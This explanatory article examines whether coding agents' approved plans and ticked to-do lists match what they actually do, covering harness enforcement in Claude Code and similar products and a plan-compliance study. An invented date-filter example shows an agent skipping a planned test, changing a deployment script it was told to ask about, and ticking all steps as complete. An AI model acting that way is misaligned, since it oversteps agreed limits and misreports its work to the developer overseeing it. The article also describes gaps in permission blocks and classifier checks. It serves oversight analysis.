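# Plans and to-do lists shown by AI agents, and what the agents actually do

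## What agents show: plans, to-do lists and approval

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for example, reads files, runs commands and edits code until it has a result. Few people want to follow every command, so many agent products also show a short plan before the work begins and a checklist with items ticked off as the work goes on. Some ask the user to approve the plan before the agent starts.

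How far users can rely on a plan as a forecast of an agent's work, and on ticked to-do items as a record of it, depends on how the agent produces them. Much of the public information about this concerns two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### The agent loop and the harness

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in ordinary software, called the harness, and run the two in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt containing instructions, a description of the available tools, some facts about the user's machine, and the user's request. The model then generates either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as run a command. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output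 to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop can repeat hundreds of times for one request. It ends when the model generates a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user. The recorded sequence of actions and results is called the agent's trajectory.

Claude Code works the same way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a cycle of gathering context, acting and verifying the result. It defines the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context, meaning the text the model gets to see. In its example of a request to fix failing tests, the model might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The sequence isn't set in advance, because the error messages affect which files the model opens next.

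The harness also applies permissions, so it can refuse a tool call or hold it until the user agrees. It keeps the prompt within the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. When a long run nears that limit, the harness replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

### Three displays

An agent shows its plan before it starts the work. The Agent Client Protocol is an open standard for connecting agents to code editors. Its *Agent plan* defines a plan as a description of how the agent intends to carry out a task, given as either a list of steps or a formatted document. Some products have a plan mode, in which the agent is meant to investigate and write a plan but not change anything yet.

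According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, after Claude Code presents a plan, the user can accept it, edit its text or send the agent back to plan further. Accepting the plan also changes which kinds of action the agent can take without asking.

While an agent works, the user may see a to-do list that marks each item as pending, in progress or completed. The list looks like the approved plan with boxes added, so a user could easily confuse the two, which have separate origins in Codex. Daniel Vaughan's *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), an independent developer's article, explains that the model writes the plan offered for review as free text, while a tool named `update_plan` maintains the list during execution. If that tool is switched off, the user can still approve a plan, but nothing updates it afterwards.

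The agent also uses the list itself. According to Vaughan, a model without a record of finished steps may start repeating them after a compaction, so Codex includes the list in later prompts. Newer models seem to need this less. According to Anthropic's release notes, version 2.1.233 of Claude Code removed the to-do tools from recent models such as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, though users can switch them back on. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (2026) covered this version in mid-August. Codex made its own list optional, and off by default, in pre-release versions from 31 August.

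The explanations for these changes mostly concern whether a list is useful, not whether its ticks were accurate. Anthropic's *Todo tracking* states that newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list, and advises developers to turn the list on only if their application logs it or uses it to show progress. Vaughan cites conflicts with outside trackers such as Jira and the overhead of updating a list in automated runs that no one watches. A person using a current model may therefore approve a plan and then see no checklist.

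### Why the display and the actions can part

Once the user has approved a plan, it is text in the model's context. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such a plan "only *advisory* and without enforcement". They studied programming agents whose developers had written a standard workflow into the instructions, rather than agents that write a plan and show it to a user, but the same mechanism should apply. The model generates each action from everything in its context, and the plan is one passage among many. In a long run, the context fills up with file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan's influence may shrink as this happens.

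An agent can also lose the plan during compaction, when earlier conversation is replaced with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary keeps the user's requests and key code but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A condition such as "ask me before you change this file" could be lost this way. A harness can put the plan back into the prompt, as Codex does with its list, but the model still chooses each action anew.

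Another weakness is that the model doing the work often sets the completion marks itself. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code sessions that have the list, Claude adds an item as pending, sets it to in progress on starting, and marks it completed when the task "finishes successfully". Each change is a tool call. The set of Codex tools that Bolin prints has separate tools for planning and running commands. Running a command doesn't tick off an item, and the model can tick one off without having run anything. The Agent Client Protocol's basic plan entry has fields for a description, a priority and a status, but none for evidence, such as a pointer to the test run that justified the tick.

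OpenAI has tried to make the marks reliable by instructing the model. The code change that introduced the Codex planning tool, *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, includes an instruction to call the tool again after each finished step. A later revision of the prompt, *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)*, adds that every item must pass through "in progress" and that the model should not complete items in batches. It also lets the model mark all planned steps as completed if a single pass of work covered them. Like the plan, these rules are text in the model's context, so they are also only advisory.

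A tick is still some evidence that an item is done, because the model has the results of its recent actions in its context when it sets one. But the same model also decides when to end the run. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ordinarily stops when "Claude judges it has completed the task" or needs more context from the user. One misjudgement can therefore affect the work, the to-do list and the decision to stop. A model that wrongly treats an old test as covering a new feature will probably skip writing the new test, tick that item, and report that it has finished. Someone who looks only at the display can't catch the error, because the tick and the report are consistent with each other.

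### Prediction, tracking and trust

Three questions about these displays are easy to run together:

- Does the display predict the actions? To find out, one compares the approved plan with the trajectory. Liu and colleagues count an agent as fully compliant if its trajectory contains all the planned phases, in the planned order, and no others.
- Does the display track the actions? Here the comparison is between each completion mark and what the agent had done by the time it set the mark.
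- Does the display change how much the user trusts the agent? Trajectories cannot answer this, because it is a question about people. The useful result would be calibrated trust, meaning that users trust a plan or a result when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong.

An agent that does well on one of these questions may still do badly on the others. It could abandon its plan after two minutes but keep an accurate list of what it did instead, or follow the plan exactly but tick each item before starting it. The ticked list might raise the user's confidence by the same amount in both cases.

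A plan can also be useful because it steers the model, even if nobody learns anything from it. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*, a guide to written plan documents for Codex, says its template is meant both to give users feedback and to guide the model to implement what the plan specifies. Evidence that agents do better work with a plan therefore doesn't show that the person reading the plan learns what the agent will do.

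### An invented example: the date filter

Suppose that a developer asks an agent to add a date filter to a report page. (The case is invented.) The agent proposes five steps:

1. Read the report module.
2. Write a failing test for the filter, that is, a test that fails now and should pass once the filter works.
3. Edit one file.
4. Run the tests.
5. Ask before touching the deployment script, which puts new versions of the site on the live server.

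The developer approves. The agent reads the module, edits the file and a second one, runs the existing tests, changes the deployment script without asking, and ticks all five items.

| Planned step | What the agent did | Deviation | Is the tick accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report module | Read it | None | Yes |
| Write a failing test | Wrote no test | Step omitted | No |
| Edit one file | Edited that file and another | Action added | Only in part |
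| Run the tests | Ran the existing tests | None | Yes |
| Ask before touching the deployment script | Changed it without asking | Stopping point ignored | No |

A deviation is any difference between the plan and the trajectory. The table contains three kinds: an omitted step, an added action and an ignored stopping point. The fourth kind, a changed order, would have occurred if the agent had written the test after editing the file. This can matter because a test that never had the chance to fail is weaker evidence that the edit did anything. The false ticks on steps 2 and 5 are a separate fault. Without them, the agent would have deviated from the plan just as much, but the developer could have seen that something was missing.

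The tick on step 4 is accurate but misleading. The tests ran, and perhaps they all passed, but none of them covers the date filter because the agent skipped step 2. A developer who sees "run the tests" ticked will probably assume that the filter was tested.

Step 5 is odder because it sets a condition on the work instead of describing a task. If the filter had needed no change to the deployment script, the agent would have had nothing to ask, and none of the three usual statuses would fit. A tick could mean that the agent asked, that it didn't need to ask, or that it went ahead without asking. Version 2 of Agent Client Protocol's *Agent plan* has a fourth status, "cancelled", which at least lets an agent show that it dropped a step.

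### When a deviation is good sense

The agent wrote its plan before doing the work, and it can learn some of what it needs to know only along the way. Suppose the report page gets its data through a shared query file, and the filter cannot work unless that file accepts dates. The agent should then edit this second file, because keeping to its one-file plan would leave the filter broken. Replanning means changing the remaining steps because of what the agent has found during a run. The Agent Client Protocol explicitly allows agents to add, remove or modify plan entries as they discover new requirements.

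Skipping a planned step can also be reasonable. Liu and colleagues observed that GPT-5 mini, one of the models they studied, often skipped the planned step of reproducing a bug when the problem was easy and the bug report probably contained enough information to locate the fault. They also note that actions outside the plan can be a distraction but are not necessarily bad. A raw count of deviations therefore includes both good and bad decisions.

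The change to the deployment script is harder to excuse, because step 5 was meant to leave that decision to the developer. The change may have been correct, and the filter might have failed on the live site without it, but those were reasons to ask the developer first. Replanning can justify a different route to the goal without justifying the removal of a check that the user was relying on.

It also matters whether the user can see that the plan has changed. Under the *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)* revision, the model must explain why whenever it changes the plan partway through a task. However, the display may hide the change. The Agent Client Protocol requires each update to contain the complete list and the editor to replace the old checklist with it, so a deleted step disappears unless the editor keeps earlier versions. In the date-filter case, the agent could have deleted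 step 2, reworded step 3 as "edit the report files", and accurately ticked steps 1, 3 and 4, while the developer still believed that a test for the filter existed.

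## What approving a plan permits and what the software enforces

When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the harness switches the session to a different permission mode, the setting that determines which actions the agent can take without asking. The new mode doesn't depend on the plan's contents. After the user approves a plan to edit one file, the agent can edit any file in the project, though it may have to ask before each edit, depending on which approval option the user chose. Cursor, Snowflake's Cortex Code and xAI's Grok Build also document plan approval as the start of building, without restricting the agent to the steps the user read.

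### What Claude Code blocks during planning

In plan mode, Claude can read files, run shell commands to explore the project, and write a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, file edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in one kind of session. The harness enforces this block. Anthropic's developer guide lists the permission mode among the checks the harness applies to tool calls, so the block should hold even if the model ignores its instructions.

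Shell commands are harder to sort, because the same shell can list a directory or overwrite a file. If auto mode is available, a second model called the classifier reviews each command issued during planning, and the harness runs those the classifier approves. If auto mode isn't available, or the user has turned off this use of the classifier, the harness asks the user to approve any command outside a built-in read-only set.

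Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the classifier as aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Its default rules allow local file operations in the project directory. Anthropic doesn't specify whether stricter rules apply during planning, so the classifier might allow a shell command that rewrites a source file, even though the harness would block the same change made with the edit tool. According to Anthropic, versions 2.1.212 to 2.1.217 were stricter, prompting the user about every command outside the read-only set even when auto mode was available.

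The harness doesn't enforce plan mode's blocks in interactive terminal sessions where bypass permissions mode is available. In bypass permissions mode, nearly all tool calls run without prompts or safety checks. Claude is still instructed to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit anyway, the edit runs.

Making bypass permissions available removes the block, even if the mode is not active. One startup option does this by adding bypass permissions to the modes that the user can switch to later. A user could start a session with that option, choose plan mode and see "plan mode on" in the status bar. Unless they had set up their own permission rules, the only safeguard against an edit would then be the model's instructions.

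This could affect many people, because Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass permissions mode. But it didn't report how many of those sessions use plan mode, and people who skip permission prompts may be less interested in approving plans.

### Ronacher's inspection of December 2025

Plan mode looked much weaker to one outside developer nine months before the September documentation. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, examined how Claude Code's plan mode worked, including the text it gave the model and the tools it left available. When plan mode started, the harness added a short prompt with instructions not to change any settings, make commits or edit anything except the plan file. The prompt also included four suggested phases of work: understand the request, design an approach, review it, and write the final plan.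 The model then received periodic reminders that the session was read-only.

Ronacher found that the edit tool was still available, though he had expected the tools to become read-only. The model seemed to be using the edit tool to write the plan file. He found "no other enforcement from what I can tell" apart from the added prompt.

Anthropic may have added the edit block after he wrote this, but his account doesn't rule out that the block already existed. He normally ran Claude Code in what he calls YOLO mode, which gives the agent all permissions. If he used that mode for his inspection, and the December release handled it as the current one does, he would have found instructions and no block. The presence of the edit tool doesn't settle whether the block existed either, because the model needs the tool to write its plan, and a harness can leave it available while rejecting edits to any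 other file.

Ronacher also recalls that an early version of plan mode kept asking him for approval because it hadn't inherited his permissions. So the harness played some part in plan mode before he inspected it, although a prompt the user can accept is a weaker restriction than a block.

A direct test would have been to have the model attempt an edit in plan mode, in a session without bypass permissions, and see whether the harness rejected it, but Ronacher doesn't describe one. His article is good evidence of the model's instructions and tools in December 2025, and the documentation is good evidence of Anthropic's claims about the harness by September 2026. Neither identifies the release that introduced the block, so its date remains unknown.

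Anthropic has revised its account since then. In September, it said the exception covered all sessions with bypass permissions available. By November, it said the exception covered only interactive terminal sessions, and that the blocks still apply in non-interactive runs and in the VS Code chat panel. The revision may reflect a change to the software or just a more exact description of it.

Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, says that Claude cannot edit files until the engineer accepts the plan, but doesn't mention the exception. Even when the documentation is correct, the software that blocks edits can have bugs, and users have reported agents editing files in plan mode.

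### What each approval option permits

Claude Code's approval prompt has two options for approving a plan and one for declining it. The wording of the first option depends on the session, which gives five possibilities in all.

| Option | Mode that follows | Edits to project files | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and use auto mode | Auto | Run without asking | The classifier reviews most of them |
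| Yes, auto-accept edits (if auto mode is unavailable) | Accept edits | Run without asking | Read-only and common file commands run; others need the user's consent |
| Yes, and switch to bypass permissions (if the user started the session with it enabled) | Bypass permissions | Run without asking | Run without asking, with a few exceptions |
| Yes, manually approve edits | Manual | The user approves each one | The user approves most of them |
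| No, keep planning | Plan | Blocked, except as described above | As during planning |

By choosing one of these options, the user decides how much supervision the agent gets for everything it does next. None of the options limits the agent to the files or commands named in the plan.

Anthropic made auto mode the default starting mode on its main individual and team plans in August 2026, and its November documentation lists auto mode as the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. In this mode, the agent can make most edits inside the project directory without a check by the user or the classifier. The main exceptions are edits to protected paths, a list of sensitive files and directories that includes Git's own data and shell configuration files.

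Auto mode also "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", although Claude is still meant to ask when the user's prompt explicitly relies on Claude asking questions. A developer can therefore use one keypress to approve a plan containing the step "ask before touching the deployment script" and start a mode that encourages the agent to ask less. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a step in an approved plan counts as an explicit request to ask.

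Users seem to think about plans before approving them. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts. We can't tell from these figures whether users reject the right plans, and some rejections may only be requests for more detail. But if users think more about the plan than about later prompts, they are focusing on a text that the harness doesn't enforce.

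Users can also approve a plan by accident. According to Anthropic's September documentation, they could press Shift+Tab again to leave plan mode without approving anything. In the November version, Anthropic warns that the same keys approve the plan if the approval prompt is open, and that users should press Esc first.

An approved plan may not include everything the user and the agent agreed on. An optional setting adds a choice that approves the plan and clears the planning conversation. If the user mentioned a condition during planning and the agent never wrote it into the plan, clearing the conversation would presumably erase it.

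In cloud sessions of Cowork, a companion product, a hook (a script that the harness runs at set points) could previously replace the approved plan before the model read it. Anthropic's release notes for 9 November 2026 describe a fix, and the model now reads the original.

### Checks on later actions

The classifier in auto mode is the closest thing in Claude Code to an automatic check on what the agent does after approval. Among other things, it blocks actions that go beyond the user's request. Claude Code's own requests to the classifier contain the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and tool calls other than simple lookups such as file reads. They could also include the plan, since the model writes it with a tool call. However, Anthropic's long list of what the classifier blocks by default has no rule about departures from an approved plan.

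A boundary that the user states in the conversation has more force. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block a deployment until the user lifts the restriction. The working model can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the boundary by rereading the conversation, so the boundary can be lost if compaction removes the message that states it. If the user needs a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness applies in every permission mode.

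Anthropic leaves it to the user's team to compare the finished work with the plan. Its lesson for engineering teams recommends saving the approved plan as `plan.md` in the project and checking the changes against it in a later review. It also suggests using a hook to keep the plan and code consistent, and tracking how often the finished changes still match the plan. The advice to track this suggests that plan mode does not guarantee a match.

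The lesson advises teams to update `plan.md` in the same commit (a saved set of changes) when the implementation departs from the plan. This keeps the document accurate for later readers, but it makes a match between the plan and the implementation harder to interpret. As with a rewritten to-do list, the latest version can hide a departure from what the engineer approved, so the reviewer would need to check the earlier version too.

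### Cursor, Cortex Code and Grok Build

Cursor's *Plan Mode*, Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* and xAI's *Plan Mode* describe similar plan modes in other products. The documents differ mostly in how precisely they describe the limits.

| Product | Blocked before approval | What enforces it | Permissions after approval | Later check against the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | File edits, with an exception for some bypass sessions | Harness, plus instructions | The mode that the user picks when approving | Only if the team sets one up |
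| Cursor | Planning comes before any code; no list of blocked actions | Not specified | Not specified | None described |
| Cortex Code | File changes, commands that change anything, SQL that changes data or tables | Not specified | Full tool access, subject to the chat's approval setting | None described |
| Grok Build | Edits to anything but the plan file | Harness, for edit tools only | The permission mode from before planning | None described |

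In plan mode, Grok Build's harness rejects edits outside the plan file, even if the user has chosen to approve every action automatically. Claude Code is less strict and drops the block in terminal sessions with bypass permissions available. But xAI, which gives the most candid account, warns that Grok Build's plan mode controls the edit tools and not the shell, so a command can still write to a file by redirecting its output there. The edit block also doesn't apply to subagents, additional agents that the main agent starts for parts of a task. With automatic approval on, a Grok Build session could change files by either route before the user has seen a plan.

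Grok Build opens its approval screen even when the plan is empty, so a record of approval doesn't prove that the plan had any steps.

Cortex Code, Snowflake's agent for programming and data work, also restricts database access in plan mode. It can run SQL queries that read data, but not statements that change data or alter tables. Snowflake calls the mode read-only but doesn't say whether the harness enforces this or the model is only instructed to comply.

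When the user clicks Build, Cortex Code returns to its ordinary Agent mode and attaches the plan file to the model's context. Snowflake promises that the agent will follow the plan even if the user has edited it, but the only mechanism it describes is the attached text, which has the same limits as any other plan in a model's context. A separate setting determines whether the agent needs consent for a particular action. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the default uses the user's approval settings for tools, edits and web addresses, while Bypass Approvals turns off manual approval for every tool call.

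Cursor's documentation covers enforcement in the least detail, though the product may still have some. If the agent builds the wrong thing, the documentation recommends reverting the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again. This is sensible, but it relies on the user noticing the mismatch in the finished work.

Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, similarly has a read-only planning agent that passes the approved plan to the agent the user was working with before. Salesforce's development agent and the assistant described in Unity's *Create and approve implementation plans with Plan mode* switch to an Agent mode once the user approves the plan.

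### Who writes the list and who ticks it

Claude Code stores the approved plan separately from the to-do list, as a text file in a plans folder. Ronacher found no structure in the file beyond the text, which makes automatic checking difficult. A harness can easily test whether a file is on a list of permitted files, but it can't directly compare a tool call with a paragraph of prose.

The to-do list started as an aid for the model. Anthropic announced in its release notes for 30 April 2025 that Claude has a list to help it "stay on track and be more organized". In August it added a command that lets users display the current items. Anthropic doesn't mention copying the plan's steps into Claude's to-do list in its description of plan approval, so the plan and the list that Claude writes and ticks off can differ from the start.

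Cursor combines plans and to-do lists. According to Cursor, plan mode gives the model tools to create and update plans, and the user can add or remove to-dos in the plan. This lets the user add a missing step before work begins. Cursor doesn't specify who decides that a to-do is finished.

In Cortex Code, the plan appears in the chat as a card with a task list. Snowflake states that the card updates as each task completes, but doesn't explain whether the model marks a task complete or the harness infers it from the agent's actions. A user can pause a build and later tell the agent to continue "from the last completed step". If the agent relies on the card to find that step, a false completion mark could make it skip unfinished work.

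### Would anything stop the edit to the second file?

In the date-filter example, the developer approved a plan to edit one file, and the agent also edited a second. In Claude Code, the approval would not prevent the second edit. If the developer had chosen auto mode, automatic acceptance of edits, or bypass permissions, that edit would run without a prompt.

If the developer had chosen to approve edits manually, the harness would show the second edit and wait for an answer. It would ask the same way about the planned edit, so the developer would have to remember which file the plan named. An experiment commissioned by Anthropic suggests that people often approve such prompts without noticing a problem. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The share who caught it was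 about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and developers might be more careful with their own code. But an unplanned edit to an ordinary source file is much harder to notice than a dangerous command.

The result would also depend on settings in the other products. Grok Build would return to whatever permission mode the developer had used before planning. Cortex Code would ask about the second file if the developer's settings required approval for edits.

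Claude Code treats the deployment script like any other project file, even though the plan singled it out. In auto mode, ordinary project edits never reach the classifier, so it wouldn't check a change to the script even if the developer had typed an instruction to leave the script alone. The classifier does check production deployments and blocks them by default, so auto mode might stop the agent from deploying the new version but would let it change the script. To enforce step 5, the developer could add an ask rule covering edits to the script, which forces a prompt even in auto mode. Approving the plan doesn't create this rule.

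Permission checks can't catch the missing test, because the harness checks an action when the model makes a tool call, and a skipped step produces no call. To find an omission, a person or program has to compare the finished work with the plan, as a few research prototypes do.

A more specific plan would make this comparison easier. The sample plan in Anthropic's lesson lists the files that will change, the order of the work, and the tests that will serve as proof. If the date-filter plan had done the same, a short script could have compared its list of files with the files the agent changed, and flagged the second file and the deployment script as additions and the test file as missing. The developer would still have had to decide whether each departure was justified.

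## How closely coding agents follow a plan they are given

If the harness doesn't enforce a plan, how closely an agent follows it depends on the model. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues measured this for four models that had been given a plan for fixing bugs. The paper has also appeared as *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, and in that version they analysed 16,991 trajectories.

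All the runs used SWE-agent, a research harness that includes the plan in its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every run. No user saw or approved this plan, so the results are only indirect evidence of how closely agents follow plans that users have approved.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the open models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a small coding model. Most runs used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that check whether the agent's change resolves it.

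### The standard plan and its variations

The standard plan has four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the application code to fix the bug.
4. Validation: run the reproduction test and write further tests to check the fix.

Liu and colleagues ran every model on every issue under eight versions of the instructions. The first four were the standard plan, no plan, the plan without reproduction, and the plan without validation. A fifth added running the project's existing tests at the start and end, and a sixth added writing a summary of the changes. The seventh moved reproduction to after the patch, and the eighth repeated the standard plan every five steps.

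### Turning actions into phases

A trajectory consists of commands and edits, and each one has to be assigned to a phase. Liu and colleagues built on a method from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For that method, two of the researchers and GPT-5 separately labelled the actions available to the agents, and the two researchers settled any disagreements.

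Many actions can serve more than one phase, so an action's label also depends on the type of file and whether the agent has already edited the application code. Editing application code counts as patching. Under the 2025 rules, creating a test file counts as part of locating the bug if it happens before the agent's first patch, and as validation if it happens afterwards. The same applies to running a Python script. The 2026 study splits locating the bug into navigation and reproduction, and separates newly written tests from existing ones.

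The software then merges consecutive actions in the same phase. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 found the faulty file, wrote and ran a test, edited the file, ran a broader test, edited the file again to handle unusual cases, and repeated the test. Using the first letter of each phase, the run is recorded as N R P V P V. It counts as fully compliant because an agent may return to an earlier phase.

The labels don't measure quality. The 2025 rules don't check whether a new test fails on the faulty code, so a useless test would get the same label as a good one.

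### The compliance formulas

Liu and colleagues calculate three scores for each trajectory, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Phase compliance (PPC)** = planned phases that occur ÷ all planned phases.
- **Order compliance (POC)** = the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order ÷ all planned phases.
- **Phase fidelity (PPF)** = all planned phases ÷ (all planned phases + kinds of unplanned phase that occur).

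The overall score, plan compliance (PC), is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

An agent that only navigates and patches carries out two of the four planned phases, so its phase compliance is 2/4 = 0.5. Its order compliance is also 0.5, because the two phases are in the right order but the formula still divides by four. It does nothing outside the plan, so its phase fidelity is 4/4 = 1. Its overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

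An agent that skips nothing can still lose points for working out of order. In another published example, the agent started reproduction at step 1, navigation at step 5, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. Three of the four first occurrences (reproduction, patching and validation) are in the planned order, so order compliance is 0.75. If the other two scores are 1, the overall score is about 0.91.

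The formula penalises an omission twice, once for the missing phase and once in the order score. Skipping one of the four phases gives an overall score of about 0.83, while adding one unplanned kind of work gives about 0.93. Neither the amount of unplanned work nor its importance affects the score. In the date-filter example, the edits to the second file and the deployment script would not lower the score, because both would count as patching, which the standard plan includes.

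### What the four models did

| Model | Planned phases and order | Work outside the plan | Compliance on solved issues, compared with unsolved ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Usually all four, in order | A notable amount | Higher (p = 0.00001) |
| GPT-5 mini | Usually skipped reproduction | Some | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.285) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Often skipped phases or changed their order | Almost none (fidelity 0.99) | Higher, but not significantly (p = 0.60) |
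| DeepSeek-R1 | Lowest compliance on both | Less than Devstral-small or GPT-5 mini | Higher (p = 0.032) |

Devstral-small did the planned work but also work that wasn't in the plan, while DeepSeek-V3 added little to the plan but sometimes skipped a test it called for.

Some of the extra work was useful. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran the project's existing tests, which the standard plan doesn't mention. Liu and colleagues consider this good practice and treat it as a sign that the plan is incomplete.

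They also conclude that following the plan helps all the agents resolve issues, but the comparison in the last column supports a link for only two of the four models. Even for those two, it doesn't show that compliance caused the success. A hard issue can lead an agent both to stray from the plan and to fail to fix the issue, and stopping before validation may both lower a run's compliance score and leave the issue unsolved. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on harder issues, which may be why its compliance was slightly higher on the issues it failed to solve.

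A run's score may be a poor guide to whether its fix works. Two published runs that went straight from navigation to patching would both score about 0.63. In one, the agent submitted a fix that didn't work. In the other, which Liu, Chen and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-V3 fixed a bug in Django, a web framework, with a single edit and no validation.

### Trained habits

A model may perform the planned phases because the plan lists them, or because it learned to work that way in training. The runs without a plan help separate these explanations. In those runs, the prompt's only instruction was to make changes that satisfied the issue's requirements.

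Devstral-small still followed most of the standard workflow, with some other work in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of it, often skipping the reproduction step. The two DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched. Devstral-small's high phase and order scores under the standard plan are therefore weak evidence that it was following the plan, since it would have done much the same without one.

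All four models solved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and larger for the DeepSeek models. It was largest for DeepSeek-R1, even though that model had followed the plan least. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can improve a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't carry it out properly.

If a plan matches what a model usually does, the model's work can match the plan whether or not the model uses it. The altered plans are more informative because they differ from the model's usual routine.

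When the plan put reproduction after patching, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Its order compliance on solved issues was 0.75, which is the score an agent gets for performing all four phases in the old order. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as the new plan specified, but it had also done so without a plan, so its apparent compliance could be habit too.

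The runs in which the plan left out reproducing the bug are better evidence that the text of the plan matters. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs, but less consistently than when they had no plan. Apparently, omitting a step from a plan can discourage a model from taking it. These plans only omitted the step and didn't forbid it, so the runs don't show how the models would respond to an instruction such as "do not write tests".

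In these runs, an agent that behaved exactly as before would get a lower fidelity score. The plan has three phases instead of four, so each unplanned kind of work lowers the score more, and reproduction now counts as unplanned. Devstral-small scored 1.00 for both phases and order on solved issues, but only 0.53 for fidelity.

### Bad plans and unstable runs

Leaving the reproduction phase out of the plan notably reduced the number of issues that Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved. Leaving out validation made only a slight difference to DeepSeek-V3 but hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because GPT-5 mini relied on that phase to catch and correct faulty patches. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can be worse than no plan.

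Adding steps to the plan had mixed effects. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran existing tests, so telling them to do so changed their results little. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer issues with this step, possibly because the long test output at the start led it to set up the test environment instead of finding the bug. Adding a summary step at the end made little difference to any model except DeepSeek-R1.

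DeepSeek-R1's results under the altered plans are hard to interpret. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote tool calls as ordinary text in 349 runs, and the harness couldn't execute them. It had tool-calling failures in 413 runs when the only change was an added request for a summary. Such a request shouldn't make bug fixing harder, so the low scores probably reflect these tool-calling failures more than a refusal to follow the plan.

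Small differences in the number of solved issues also mean little. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and found significant differences between the runs. GPT-5 mini had the same outcome in all three runs on 401 of the 500 issues, and DeepSeek-R1 on only 287. DeepSeek-V3's improvement from 191 to 196 solved issues under the reordered plan could easily be due to chance. The compliance scores varied less, and they stayed nearly identical when the researchers counted only the issues with consistent outcomes.

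### When skipping a step helped

Each model solved some issues without a plan that it had failed to solve with the standard plan. Accounting for variation between runs reduced the number of these issues from 34 to 4 for GPT-5 mini, from 28 to 16 for Devstral-small, from 23 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 11 to 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

They inspected these cases and found the same problem in all four models. Under the standard plan, the model wrote an incorrect reproduction test, then repeatedly changed its patch to try to pass it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Reproduction seems to be a common difficulty. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that a separate study of agent runs by Ceka and colleagues also identified it as a weak point.

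Skipping a step can therefore help when the agent is bad at that step. However, Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation: the model may have seen the solution during training. It would then not need to investigate the bug, and following the plan would only interfere with recalling the solution. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

### A long context and regular reminders

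If a plan loses influence as the context fills up, repeating it should help. All four models solved more issues when the harness repeated the standard plan every five steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agents spending less time on side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories.

The effect on compliance was narrower, with an improvement for DeepSeek-V3 and little change for the other three. This doesn't fit well with the idea that long runs are the main reason agents depart from plans, because DeepSeek-V3's runs were short. They had 27 transitions between actions under the standard plan, compared with 179 for Devstral-small. Devstral-small already performed nearly all the planned phases in order, so it had little room to improve. GPT-5 mini had plenty of room, but its compliance barely changed, so it probably wasn't skipping reproduction just because the plan was too far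 back in the context.

Besides bringing the plan closer in the agent's context, a reminder repeats the instruction, which may give it more weight, and interrupts whatever the agent was doing. None of the eight settings used a reminder with neutral content, so the experiment can't separate these effects. It does suggest that repeating a plan is useful, which is relevant to products such as Codex that put the to-do list back into later prompts.

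Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a more selective intervention, a monitor that sent the agent a diagnostic message when it detected a problem in the trajectory and sometimes undid recent steps. The share of problematic issues that the agents solved rose by between 6.9% and 23.5%, depending on the model. The monitor checked for signs of trouble such as inefficient work, so an agent that skipped a planned test but otherwise worked normally might not have triggered it.

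### Contaminated benchmarks

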